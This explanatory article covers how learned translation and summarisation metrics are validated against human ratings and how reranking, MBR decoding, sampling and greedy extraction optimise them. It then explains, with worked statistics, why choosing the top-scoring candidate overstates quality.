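# Over-optimising generated text against a learned evaluation metric

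## What is a learned metric, and how is it checked against people?

A learned metric is a model trained to score generated text. Developers of translation, summarisation and other text-generating systems use these metrics to estimate quality without asking people to read every output. They also use them to optimise a system, either by keeping the highest-scoring of several candidate texts or by training the system to score higher. The score can then keep rising after readers stop noticing any improvement, and sometimes the text gets worse.

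*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives an example of a metric scoring a mistranslation above a correct human translation. The German source is *Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater*. *Kater* can mean a cat or a hangover, and here it means a hangover. The human translation is "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover." A search for the English text that the metric Prism-src scores highest returned "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat." Prism-src scores this translation −0.4 and the human one −1.6, where higher is better. The score is the average log-probability that a multilingual translation model assigns to the words of the translation, given the source. With natural logarithms, −0.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.67 per word and −1.6 to about 0.20. Prism-src therefore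 measures how predictable a translation is to a translation model, and a literal mistake can be very predictable.

### From counting words to predicting ratings

People remain the standard for judging text, but they are slow. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, estimated that a reliable ranking of translation systems needs 951 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, timed annotators at a median of 38 seconds per paragraph under a similar protocol. At that pace, ranking one English–German system would take very roughly ten hours of skilled work, which is practical once a year but not for a team that tests new variants every day.

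In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, offered an "automated understudy" for the human judges. BLEU is a lexical metric: it counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference, meaning a human translation of the same source. For each length $n$ from one word to four, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with repeats earning credit only as often as the reference contains them. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) writes out the whole formula:

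$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

$BP$, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. If punctuation marks count as words, the cat sentence matches the human translation on 9 of 13 single words, 4 of 12 pairs, 2 of 11 triples and 1 of 10 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of about 0.25. "He isn't sick, just badly hung over" is a decent translation, but it shares no pair of words with the reference and scores zero. Developers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where chance mismatches like this partly average out. BLEU still measures overlap with one person's wording, and good translations often use different wording.

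Learned metrics predict a human rater's judgement instead of counting matches. *BLEURT* (2020) builds on BERT, a pretrained language model, and compares the output with the reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source. It passes the source, the output and the reference separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in many languages, to get the vectors $s$, $h$ and $r$. It then computes the element-wise products $h \odot s$ and $h \odot r$ and the absolute differences $|h-s|$ and $|h-r|$, which mark where the output agrees with the other two texts and where it differs from them. A small network converts these features, together with $h$ and $r$, into a single number. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and a human-derived score for the same translation. One version was trained on 173,000 translations, scored by how much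 editing each had needed, and another on 12,000 customer-support messages in which annotators had marked the errors. A third, COMET-RANK, was trained on pairs of translations to place the better one closer to the source and the reference.

COMET-QE scores a translation without a reference. Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Are References Really Needed?*, kept COMET's architecture but gave the final network only $h$, $s$, $h \odot s$ and $|h-s|$. They trained it first on 795,269 translations with direct assessments, which are ratings from 0 to 100, and then on about 27,000 translations with marked errors. They standardised the ratings beforehand, so a score of zero means roughly an average translation in the training data, and scores are not percentages. QE stands for quality estimation, translation researchers' term for scoring without a reference. A translation system can use COMET-QE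 to score its own drafts as it translates a new text, whereas COMET ordinarily needs a reference that nobody has written yet.

MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, accepts the source with or without a reference. It starts from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters.

| Metric | Type | Input besides the output | Learned from | Score |
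|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | lexical | reference | nothing | 0 to 1, often shown as 0 to 100 |
| BLEURT | learned, reference-based | reference | human ratings | higher is better |
| COMET | learned, reference-based | source and reference | human ratings or corrections | higher is better; 0 to 1 in the 2022 version |
| COMET-QE | learned, reference-free | source | direct assessments, then marked errors | standardised, higher is better |
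| MetricX-25 | learned, with or without reference | source, optionally reference | direct assessments and marked errors | error points, lower is better |
| Prism-src | learned, reference-free | source | translations, not ratings | log-probability, closer to zero is better |

### How people score a translation

Despite its name, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a protocol for human annotators. In Freitag and colleagues' version, professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment (a sentence or short paragraph) and give each error a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor error adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors scores 25, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. A translator who marked "powerful cat" as one major mistranslation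 would give that sentence 5. The weights are a convention, and Freitag and colleagues kept 5 for major errors after trying values from 1 to 10 because it best balanced stable rankings against the power to tell systems apart.

Kocmi and colleagues point out that when a score adds up errors, repeating a flawed text doubles its penalty although the translation is no worse. A single mistake can also be counted twice. In one of their examples, "I've entered the burrata dimension" is translated with the German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also brings the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans for one mistake. Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the highlighting and the severities but drops the categories, and the annotator finishes by giving a score from 0 to 100. The burrata sentence got 70, and a sentence about transplanting vegetables, in which chard had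 become lard, got 17. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) extends ESA by showing annotators several translations of a document together. They score in steps of five, with a description for each band; 45 to 60, for instance, means usable only after substantial revision.

Annotators disagree under every protocol. Some are stricter than others. Among the six Chinese–English raters of Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient gave 0.71 times the average penalty and the most severe gave 1.26 times. Raters also use error labels differently. One English–German rater used the "awkward style" label often, while another hardly used it. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement between MQM raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, and describes this as better than agreement on simpler scales.

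Kocmi and colleagues found less agreement than that suggests. Their MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while an earlier campaign on the same translations had marked 3.37, though the two campaigns used different interfaces and presentation orders. When the same people repeated the work two months later, they re-marked at least part of the same span only 29% of the time. Averaging over raters and sentences removes much of this noise, but a learned metric trains on the scores of individual sentences, which remain imprecise.

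### Checking the metric against the ratings

To validate a metric, researchers score a set of translations that people have already rated and ask how well the two sets of scores agree. Much of this happens at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which collects outputs from many systems and pays for the human ratings. A common measure is a form of Kendall's tau. Take pairs of translations in which people rated one higher, and count the pairs that the metric orders the same way (concordant) and the pairs that it does not (discordant):

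$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

A tau of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rei and colleagues report a tau of 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for COMET-RANK on English–German data from 2019. This means BLEU ordered about 62% of the pairs correctly and COMET-RANK about 71%. The pairs were easy to order because WMT had discarded those whose human ratings were within 25 points of each other.

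Those figures are segment-level, meaning they are for individual translations. In system-level validation, researchers average each system's scores over the test set, then check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. Averaging cancels a lot of error, so system-level figures usually look much better. In the 2021 tests of COMET-QE on English–German, the version trained on marked errors had a Kendall correlation of 0.933 for systems and 0.359 for segments. The corresponding figures for BLEU were 0.378 and 0.004.

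The segment-level figure, the weaker of the two, is the relevant one for choosing between candidate translations of one sentence. Rei and colleagues note in the same 2021 work that their metrics correlate with people about as well as English–German annotators correlate with one another, and they treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling. That is a fair defence of using COMET-QE to measure quality, but it is less reassuring when a system searches for high scores. Two annotators differ partly by chance, whereas a metric gives the same wrong score to the same text every time, so a search can find and exploit the mistake.

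Learned metrics don't always outperform older ones such as BLEU. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on deliberately difficult texts in 16 language pairs. Their system-level measure compares how confidently the metric and people separate two systems. Their segment-level measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source that the metric and people order alike, ties included. Across the 14 language pairs with references, BLEU scored 0.770 at the system level and 0.543 at the segment level, compared with 0.709 and 0.539 for the 2022 version of COMET and 0.711 and 0.530 for MetricX-25. GPT-4.1, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, had the highest system-level score, 0.849, but scored only 0.489 at the segment level. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older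 metrics surprising and don't claim to have explained it. Longer passages and less familiar languages may be part of the reason.

All of these correlations describe only the outputs that were tested. Traditionally, those were whatever the competing systems produced, and nobody had searched for texts that the metric would score highly. A good correlation on such a sample is weak evidence that the metric will judge unusual texts well. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the machine outputs from WMT 2020, the average system-level Kendall correlation of the automatic metrics fell from 0.637 to 0.123 for English–German. Professional annotators rated the human translations clearly higher than the machine outputs, but the metrics did not.

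Learned metrics can also be unreliable on unusual, very poor outputs. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the 2022 COMET empty strings in place of English–German translations. The empty strings scored 0.335 on average, against 0.837 for a real system's translations. A human rater would have given the empty strings zero. Their explanation is that COMET had probably not been trained on any empty translations. For much the same reason, MetricX-25's training data includes synthetic bad translations, some of them fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

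By 2025, even the WMT sample included systems that had used automatic metrics in their own training. Lavie and colleagues recomputed the system-level results using only systems that were unlikely to have done so. The figure for the 2022 COMET rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figure for BLEU, which few developers now optimise, did not change. The comparison is indirect, because removing systems also changes the mix of quality. But the gain appears mainly among the metrics that developers are most likely to have tuned on, as one would expect if tuning makes a metric less reliable.

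### Goodhart's law and a pattern that can be tested

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down when governments relied on them for control. The same reasoning applies to a translation metric. Its correlation with quality held among texts that nobody had chosen for their scores, and may change once texts are selected by score. The law is too loose to settle much, since it gives no way to predict how much optimisation it takes for a measure to fail, or how badly it then fails.

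Over-optimisation is the narrower claim, and an experiment can refute it. The experimenter takes a fixed set of inputs and produces outputs under increasing pressure from the metric, for example by keeping the best of 1, then 10, then 100 candidates. People then rate the outputs without knowing which setting produced them. Over-optimisation occurs where the average metric score still rises while the average human rating stays level or drops. If both rise, but the metric rises by more than the ratings justify, the score is inflated but the optimisation has still improved the text. Because human ratings are noisy, it takes many of them to tell a level average from a slightly rising one. The cat sentence doesn't meet this standard because it is only one sentence, and in the experiment behind it Deutsch and colleagues judged quality with other metrics, since new human ratings would have cost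 too much.

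## How can a system find the text that a metric scores highest?

Text generators already search for high-scoring text whenever they run, but the score is their own probability. A translation model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the input $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a finished text $y$ is the product of these:

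$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which can miss the most probable text. Suppose a translation could begin with "He" (probability 0.6) or "But" (0.4), and the best way to finish it has probability 0.3 after "He" and 0.9 after "But". Greedy decoding starts with "He" and can then produce a text of probability 0.18 at most, although starting with "But" could give 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts with possible next tokens and keeping the $k$ most probable results at each step until the texts are complete. With $k = 2$, it keeps both openings after the first step.

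Probability is a useful guide to translation quality as long as the search is limited. A wider beam finds more probable texts, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that it does not consistently give better translations. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable output for every sentence of an English–German test set. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so the search can safely drop any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was empty. Beam search usually missed the most probable output, even with a beam of 100, and its translations were better as a result.

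### Replacing probability with a metric

To optimise a reference-free metric $M$ instead, a system would look for the text with the highest score out of all possible texts:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

Deutsch and colleagues observe that a generator and a reference-free metric have the same form, since both take an input and an output and return a number. Any such metric therefore defines a system that is ideal under that metric, which always outputs the highest-scoring text, $y^*$. However, $y^*$ may not be a good translation.

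A system can't check every text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne's shortcut doesn't work for a metric like COMET-QE, because the score of part of a translation doesn't limit how high the whole can score. Practical methods therefore search only a small part of the possible texts.

Direct optimisation is easy with Prism-src because its score comes from a translation model's probabilities. Deutsch and colleagues gave the source sentence to that model and ran beam search, which finds approximately the highest-scoring translation and takes about as much computation as translating the sentence normally.

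Most metrics can score text but not generate it, so researchers have tried more elaborate searches for high-scoring outputs. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Some of their methods also use a neural network to estimate how good an unfinished translation will be when finished. They found that the best algorithm depends heavily on the metric. Ling (2022), in *Enabling arbitrary translation objectives with Adaptive Tree Search*, used a related method on scores that are not a sum of word-by-word scores, and found higher-scoring outputs than reranking did.

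*Breeding Machine Translations* (2023) describes a genetic algorithm that starts from a pool of translations, combines and mutates them, and carries the high-scoring results into the next round. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024), a thesis proposal, states that the final translation never scores below the best one in the original pool, but warns that optimising a single metric this way tends to produce high-scoring translations with serious errors. A developer can also train the generator to write high-scoring text, which removes the need to search with the metric at translation time.

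### Reranking

In reranking, the generator proposes the texts and the metric only chooses among them:

1. The generator produces $N$ candidates for the input.
2. The metric scores each candidate.
3. The system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

Deutsch and colleagues used beam search for the first step and kept all the texts in the final beam. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) also used sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Beam candidates tend to resemble one another. Samples vary more, so a pool of samples contains more bad translations but may also contain a better one than beam search would find.

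The metric need not work alone. *Quality-Aware Decoding* also describes tuned reranking, which scores a candidate by a weighted sum of several reference-free metrics and the generator's log-probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \sum_{k} w_k f_k(y)$$

Here $f_k(y)$ is the score from the $k$-th source and $w_k$ is its weight. Developers tune the weights using older texts that have human references, choosing the weights whose highest-scoring outputs do best on a reference-based metric. Applying the weights to a new text requires no reference.

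Whichever score is used to choose a translation, adding candidates to the pool can never lower the score of the one chosen. However, the chosen translation can be worse if the metric overrates a bad candidate that was added.

### MBR decoding

MBR decoding lets a system use a reference-based metric when it has no reference. Ideally the system would choose the candidate $h$ with the highest average utility $u(h, r)$ over all the references $r$ that human translators might write. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, replace those unknown references with the translation model's own outputs, then approximate the average with a finite sample $r_1, \dots, r_m$:

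$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in \text{pool}} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} u(h, r_j)$$

The sampled outputs are called pseudo-references. Usually the same samples also serve as the candidates, so the system scores each sample against every sample in the pool, including itself.

Suppose the model produces three translations of the hangover sentence:

- A: "He isn't ill, he only has a hangover."
- B: "He's not sick, just badly hung over."
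- C: "He isn't ill, he only has a powerful cat."

The utility scores below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

A has the highest mean because it shares its meaning with B and much of its wording with C. If the model samples C twice, the extra column lowers A's mean to 0.70 and raises C's to 0.73, so C wins. Freitag and colleagues deliberately keep duplicates because repeated samples weight the average by the model's probabilities. If the model often makes a particular mistake, copies of that mistake raise one another's scores.

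This dependence on the model is one of three pitfalls that Freitag and colleagues identify. Another is that the metric may be unreliable when the pseudo-references are poor, because its developers validated it with good human references. One version of BLEURT that they tested includes random sentence pairs in its training data to help it score very bad translations, which are common in candidate pools. The third pitfall is that the winning text may be unlike anything the metric was designed to score, so people may rate it badly even though it scores well against a genuine reference.

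Deutsch and colleagues note that a system that reranks with a reference-free metric can optimise the exact score later used to evaluate it, whereas MBR decoding only approximates the score that a real reference would give.

### Filling the candidate pool

Either method can choose only from the texts in the pool. The simplest way to fill the pool is ancestral sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary at each step. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, plot an English–German example in which all but five of the 32,000 tokens have a probability below 0.02. Together, these unlikely tokens hold 21.4% of the probability, so about one draw in five at that step would pick one of them. Even if their share averaged only 5% per step, about 64% of 20-token translations would contain at least one unlikely token.

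Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. That number may be too large when the model is confident and too small when many continuations are reasonable. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. In one of Freitag and colleagues' examples, reaching a share of 0.9 takes almost 400 tokens, most of them very improbable individually. Epsilon sampling drops every token whose probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$ and draws from the rest:

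$$q(y_t) \propto \begin{cases} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})^{1/\tau} & \text{if } p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, at most 50 tokens can remain at any step. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the draws spread over the remaining tokens. At $\tau = 1$ their relative probabilities stay the same. At $\tau = 2$ a token that was 16 times as probable as another is only 4 times as likely to be drawn. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) describes epsilon sampling as the leading sampling technique for MBR decoding.

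The threshold can remove an error before the metric scores anything. One German test sentence says that a security service is monitoring a curfew. MBR decoding over nucleus samples chose "A security guard keeps watch over the premises", which omits the curfew. The model had given part of "premises" a probability below 0.02, so epsilon sampling could not have produced that sentence. MBR decoding over epsilon samples chose "A security guard supervises the curfew." Freitag and colleagues found the same pattern in their other examples, though they show only a handful.

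A higher temperature partly undoes this benefit. With 1,024 samples per sentence and BLEURT as the utility metric, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 improved the English–German BLEURT score from 78.6 to 79.6 on a 100-point scale, but the MQM penalty from professional translators also rose, from 1.04 to 1.26. The metric score rose in three of the four language pairs, and the human ratings got worse in all four. Both settings still beat beam search in the human ratings. This is close to over-optimisation as defined earlier, although a higher temperature changes the candidates as well as how far the search can raise the metric score.

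Sampling can also leave out the best translations. In a 2021 example from Freitag and colleagues, a German sentence describes an outbreak as coming *mit Ansage*, meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced the literal "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", with a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", which the model scored at −18.1. If these are natural logarithms, the literal version would appear about 60 times in 1,000 ancestral samples. The human version has a probability of about one in 70 million, so in practice it would never be among the samples that a metric scores.

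### Greedy extraction

An extractive summariser copies sentences from its source, so it searches over sets of sentences. There are often too many sets of $k$ sentences to score them all. *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries* (Hirao, Nishino and colleagues, 2017) reports that a topic in one of its news collections has about 238 sentences, which makes about 6 billion sets of five.

Greedy extraction starts with an empty summary. It tries adding each available sentence, keeps the one that raises the metric most, and repeats until the summary has $k$ sentences. Choosing five sentences from 238 this way takes 1,180 metric calls. Deutsch and colleagues used greedy extraction with QuestEval, a reference-free metric that generates questions from the source and from the summary and checks whether the other text contains the correct answers.

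The saving comes at the price of some missed optima. Suppose a simplified metric counts how many of six questions, *a* to *f*, a two-sentence summary answers:

| Source sentence | Questions it answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, e |
| 3 | c, d, f |

Greedy extraction takes sentence 1 first because it answers four questions. Either remaining sentence then adds only one more, so the two-sentence summary answers five. Sentences 2 and 3 together answer all six, but greedy extraction never removes a sentence it has chosen.

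Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, apply a classic result about how bad such misses can be. If $\hat{S}$ is the greedy summary and $S^*$ the best summary of the same number of sentences, then under certain conditions

$$F(\hat{S}) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) F(S^*) \approx 0.632\, F(S^*)$$

The limit must be on the number of sentences, and an empty summary must score zero. The metric $F$ must also be monotone, meaning that adding a sentence never lowers the score, and submodular, meaning that a sentence adds less when the summary already contains more. Formally, for any summary $A$ contained in a larger summary $B$, and any sentence $v$ outside $B$,

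$$F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A) \ge F(B \cup \{v\}) - F(B)$$

At any step of greedy extraction, adding all $k$ sentences of the best summary would close the gap between the current score and the best one. Because returns diminish, one of those sentences must close at least $1/k$ of the gap, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is always less than $1/e$. When $k = 2$, this bound is a quarter, so greedy extraction must reach at least 75% of the optimum. In the example it reaches five sixths, or 83%.

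No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than $1 - 1/e$ for every function of this kind unless P = NP, as *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains. Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, note that the limit also applies to coverage problems, which include the question example. They show that better guarantees are possible when the selection may include a fixed share of the items, such as half, but summaries are usually much shorter than that.

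The guarantee no longer holds if the metric is not monotone. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives an extreme example, adapted here to sentences. One sentence scores 1.1 and fixes the total at 1.1 whatever else the summary contains. Ten others score 1 each, and their scores add up. With ten sentences allowed, greedy extraction takes the first one and ends with 1.1, while the best summary scores 10. Real metrics can break monotonicity in milder ways. Lin and Bilmes show that subtracting a penalty for redundancy breaks it, and a neural network's score need not rise with every added sentence. For most learned metrics, then, greedy extraction may work well but has no guarantee. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the metric score, not the quality of the summary.

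Limiting words instead of sentences also changes the problem, because one long sentence can use up the limit. The usual remedy is to repeatedly choose the sentence with the largest gain per word, then compare the result with the best single sentence and keep whichever scores higher. This greedy method is guaranteed to reach only about 0.32 of the optimal score. Hirao and colleagues found that it did far better on ROUGE, a lexical metric that measures how much of a reference summary's wording a summary contains. On one collection, the greedy summaries averaged 0.412 for single-word overlap and the optimal ones averaged 0.427.

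### Greedy labels for training

Extractive summarisers also depend on greedy extraction for their training data. To learn which sentences to select, a model needs articles with the right sentences marked, but people usually write reference summaries in their own words. Developers therefore run greedy extraction with ROUGE as the metric and treat the chosen sentences as the correct answers. *LexLattice* (2026) calls this standard practice. Its version works with whole paragraphs and adds the one that most increases

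$$g(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{ROUGE-1}_{F_1} + \text{ROUGE-2}_{F_1}\right)$$

where ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs. It stops when no paragraph improves the score or when it has chosen 40. The $F_1$ form also penalises words that are missing from the reference, so an extra paragraph can lower the score and the 63% guarantee does not apply. Because ROUGE requires a reference, this procedure can only prepare training data, while greedy extraction with a reference-free metric can summarise any new document.

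It is unclear how much greedy search harms the labels. *Text Summarization with Oracle Expectation* (2022) reports that a beam search keeping 256 options can improve roughly 8–20% of greedy labels. Hirao and colleagues measured the overlap between greedy and optimal summaries as the number of sentences they share divided by the number of distinct sentences in the two together. The overlap averaged between 0.42 and 0.54, and they concluded that greedy summaries might be unsuitable for training. But most of their references have several equally good optimal summaries, which overlap with one another by only about 0.5 on average, so greedy summaries are not much further from an optimal summary than optimal summaries are from each other.

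### Cost and reach

For a single sentence, reranking 1,024 candidates takes 1,024 metric calls, while MBR decoding takes $1{,}024^2$, or about a million, if every candidate also serves as a pseudo-reference. Freitag and colleagues call this impractical for most uses. *Quality-Aware Decoding* proposes making fewer calls by using a reranker to shorten the list before MBR decoding chooses from it. With one reranking metric and 50 remaining candidates, this takes 3,524 calls. The low-rank method in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* computes part of the table of pairwise scores and estimates the rest.

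Saving metric calls helps less when the generator is a large language model, because generating the candidates can take longer than scoring them. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, tested the low-rank method with an eighth of the usual scoring budget, which made the whole process only 2–3% faster on texts from WMT 2024. Their own method generates eight candidates at a time, up to 512, and stops when the best score has settled. It made reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster and MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times faster, with little change in most automatic scores. These savings matter because, according to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top systems at recent WMT competitions use reranking or MBR decoding, either to translate or to build training data.

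| Procedure | Metric calls per input | Texts it can reach | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation of Prism-src | one beam search | anything the metric's own generator can write | only the limits of the search |
| Reranking | $N$ | the $N$ candidates | the pool |
| MBR decoding | $N^2$ with a shared pool | the $N$ candidates | the pool and agreement within it |
| Greedy extraction | up to $nk$ for $k$ of $n$ sentences | sets of $k$ source sentences | the source sentences |

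A small pool of candidates limits how often the metric's mistakes reach the output. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 contains a serious error that the metric always gives a top score. With 10 candidates, the error will be in the pool, and so in the output, about 1% of the time. With 1,024 candidates, this rises to 64%, even though the generator is no worse, because the metric selects from more samples. A genetic algorithm weakens this limit because it can assemble texts that the generator would almost never write.

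Greedy extraction is more constrained because it can only copy whole sentences from the source. Each sentence in the summary therefore says what its author wrote, and is grammatical if the source is well written. The summary can still leave out the main point, repeat itself, or begin with "He" when the sentence naming the man is missing.

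## Why does choosing the top score overstate quality?

A metric's score for a text depends partly on how good the text is and partly on how wrong the metric is about it. For candidate $i$ in a pool,

$$S_i = Q_i + E_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the score, $Q_i$ is the quality careful human raters would agree on, expressed on the metric's scale, and $E_i$ is the metric's error, which is positive when the score is too high. A candidate can score highest because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both. The top candidate's error therefore tends to be positive, even if the errors average zero across the pool.

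Economists call this the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated the field's value. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites the 1969 sale of drilling leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same disappointment awaits anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, with or without an auction. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the short proof. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate that is truly best. Then

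$$S_w - Q_w \;\ge\; S_w - Q_b \;\ge\; S_b - Q_b$$

The first inequality holds because no candidate is better than $b$, and the second because no candidate scores higher than $w$. The right-hand side is the metric's error on $b$. If the metric is unbiased, this error averages zero over many such pools, so the winner's average error is at least zero. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors.

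If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With ten options, it is 1.54 too high. The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in quality, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It is 0.54 for three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22 for that case after finding a mistake in their simulation.

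### How much of the gain is real?

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. Their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winning score, or 1.25, is quality.

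With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its quality averages 1.77. The score overstates quality by more than before, but the text is also better. In both cases, the gain in quality is half the gain in score.

For other values, write $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ for the standard deviations of quality and error, and $m_N$ for the average highest of $N$ standard normal draws. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] = m_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_w] = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[S_w], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

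The reliability $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, and also the share of the gain from selection that is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that breeders use the same equation, because the offspring of selected parents keep only the heritable part of their parents' advantage.

If the error instead has a standard deviation of 3, reliability falls to 0.1. The winner's average score rises to 5.58 with 16 candidates and 7.93 with 100, but its average quality is only 0.56 and 0.79. Selecting with the noisier metric raises scores much more but yields worse texts, so a developer who compared the two metrics by their score gains would choose the wrong one.

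The correlation $r$ between score and quality among the candidates is a better guide here. In this model, choosing by the metric gains a fraction $r$ of what a perfect metric would gain. That fraction is 71% when the error's standard deviation is 1 and 32% when it is 3.

Either way, quality keeps rising as the pool grows, though more and more slowly. The score is inflated, but this isn't over-optimisation. A developer who knows $\lambda$ can correct the score by multiplying it by $\lambda$, a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. The corrected score estimates the winner's quality without the inflation. The correction doesn't change which candidate wins, because it shrinks every score by the same factor.

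### Ranking systems and ranking candidates

A metric can rank systems very well and still correlate poorly with quality among the candidates for one sentence. COMET-QE, for example, matched human judgments much more closely for systems than for individual translations.

Averaging can produce a gap like that. Suppose one system's translations are better than another's by 0.3, and the metric's error on each translation has a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent, the error in a system's average score over 1,000 sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the metric will rank the better system first about 99% of the time. But for two translations of a single sentence that differ by 0.3, it will rank the better one first about 53% of the time.

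The candidates in a pool also differ less than the translations in a validation set, which mixes easy sentences with hard ones and strong systems with weak ones. A metric can get much of its correlation from scoring the hard sentences lower, which doesn't help it choose among translations of the same sentence. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) measured this on English–German data from WMT 2023. Across all the translations, the rank correlation between MetricX-23 and human MQM scores was 0.68. It fell to 0.45 for comparisons between translations of the same source, and to 0.30 when those translations also had no major errors.

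In the normal model, halving the spread of quality while the error stays the same lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.45, about as large a drop as the first. It also lowers the share of the gain that is real from a half to a fifth. Agrawal and colleagues' translations came from different systems, and samples from a single model may well differ even less in quality.

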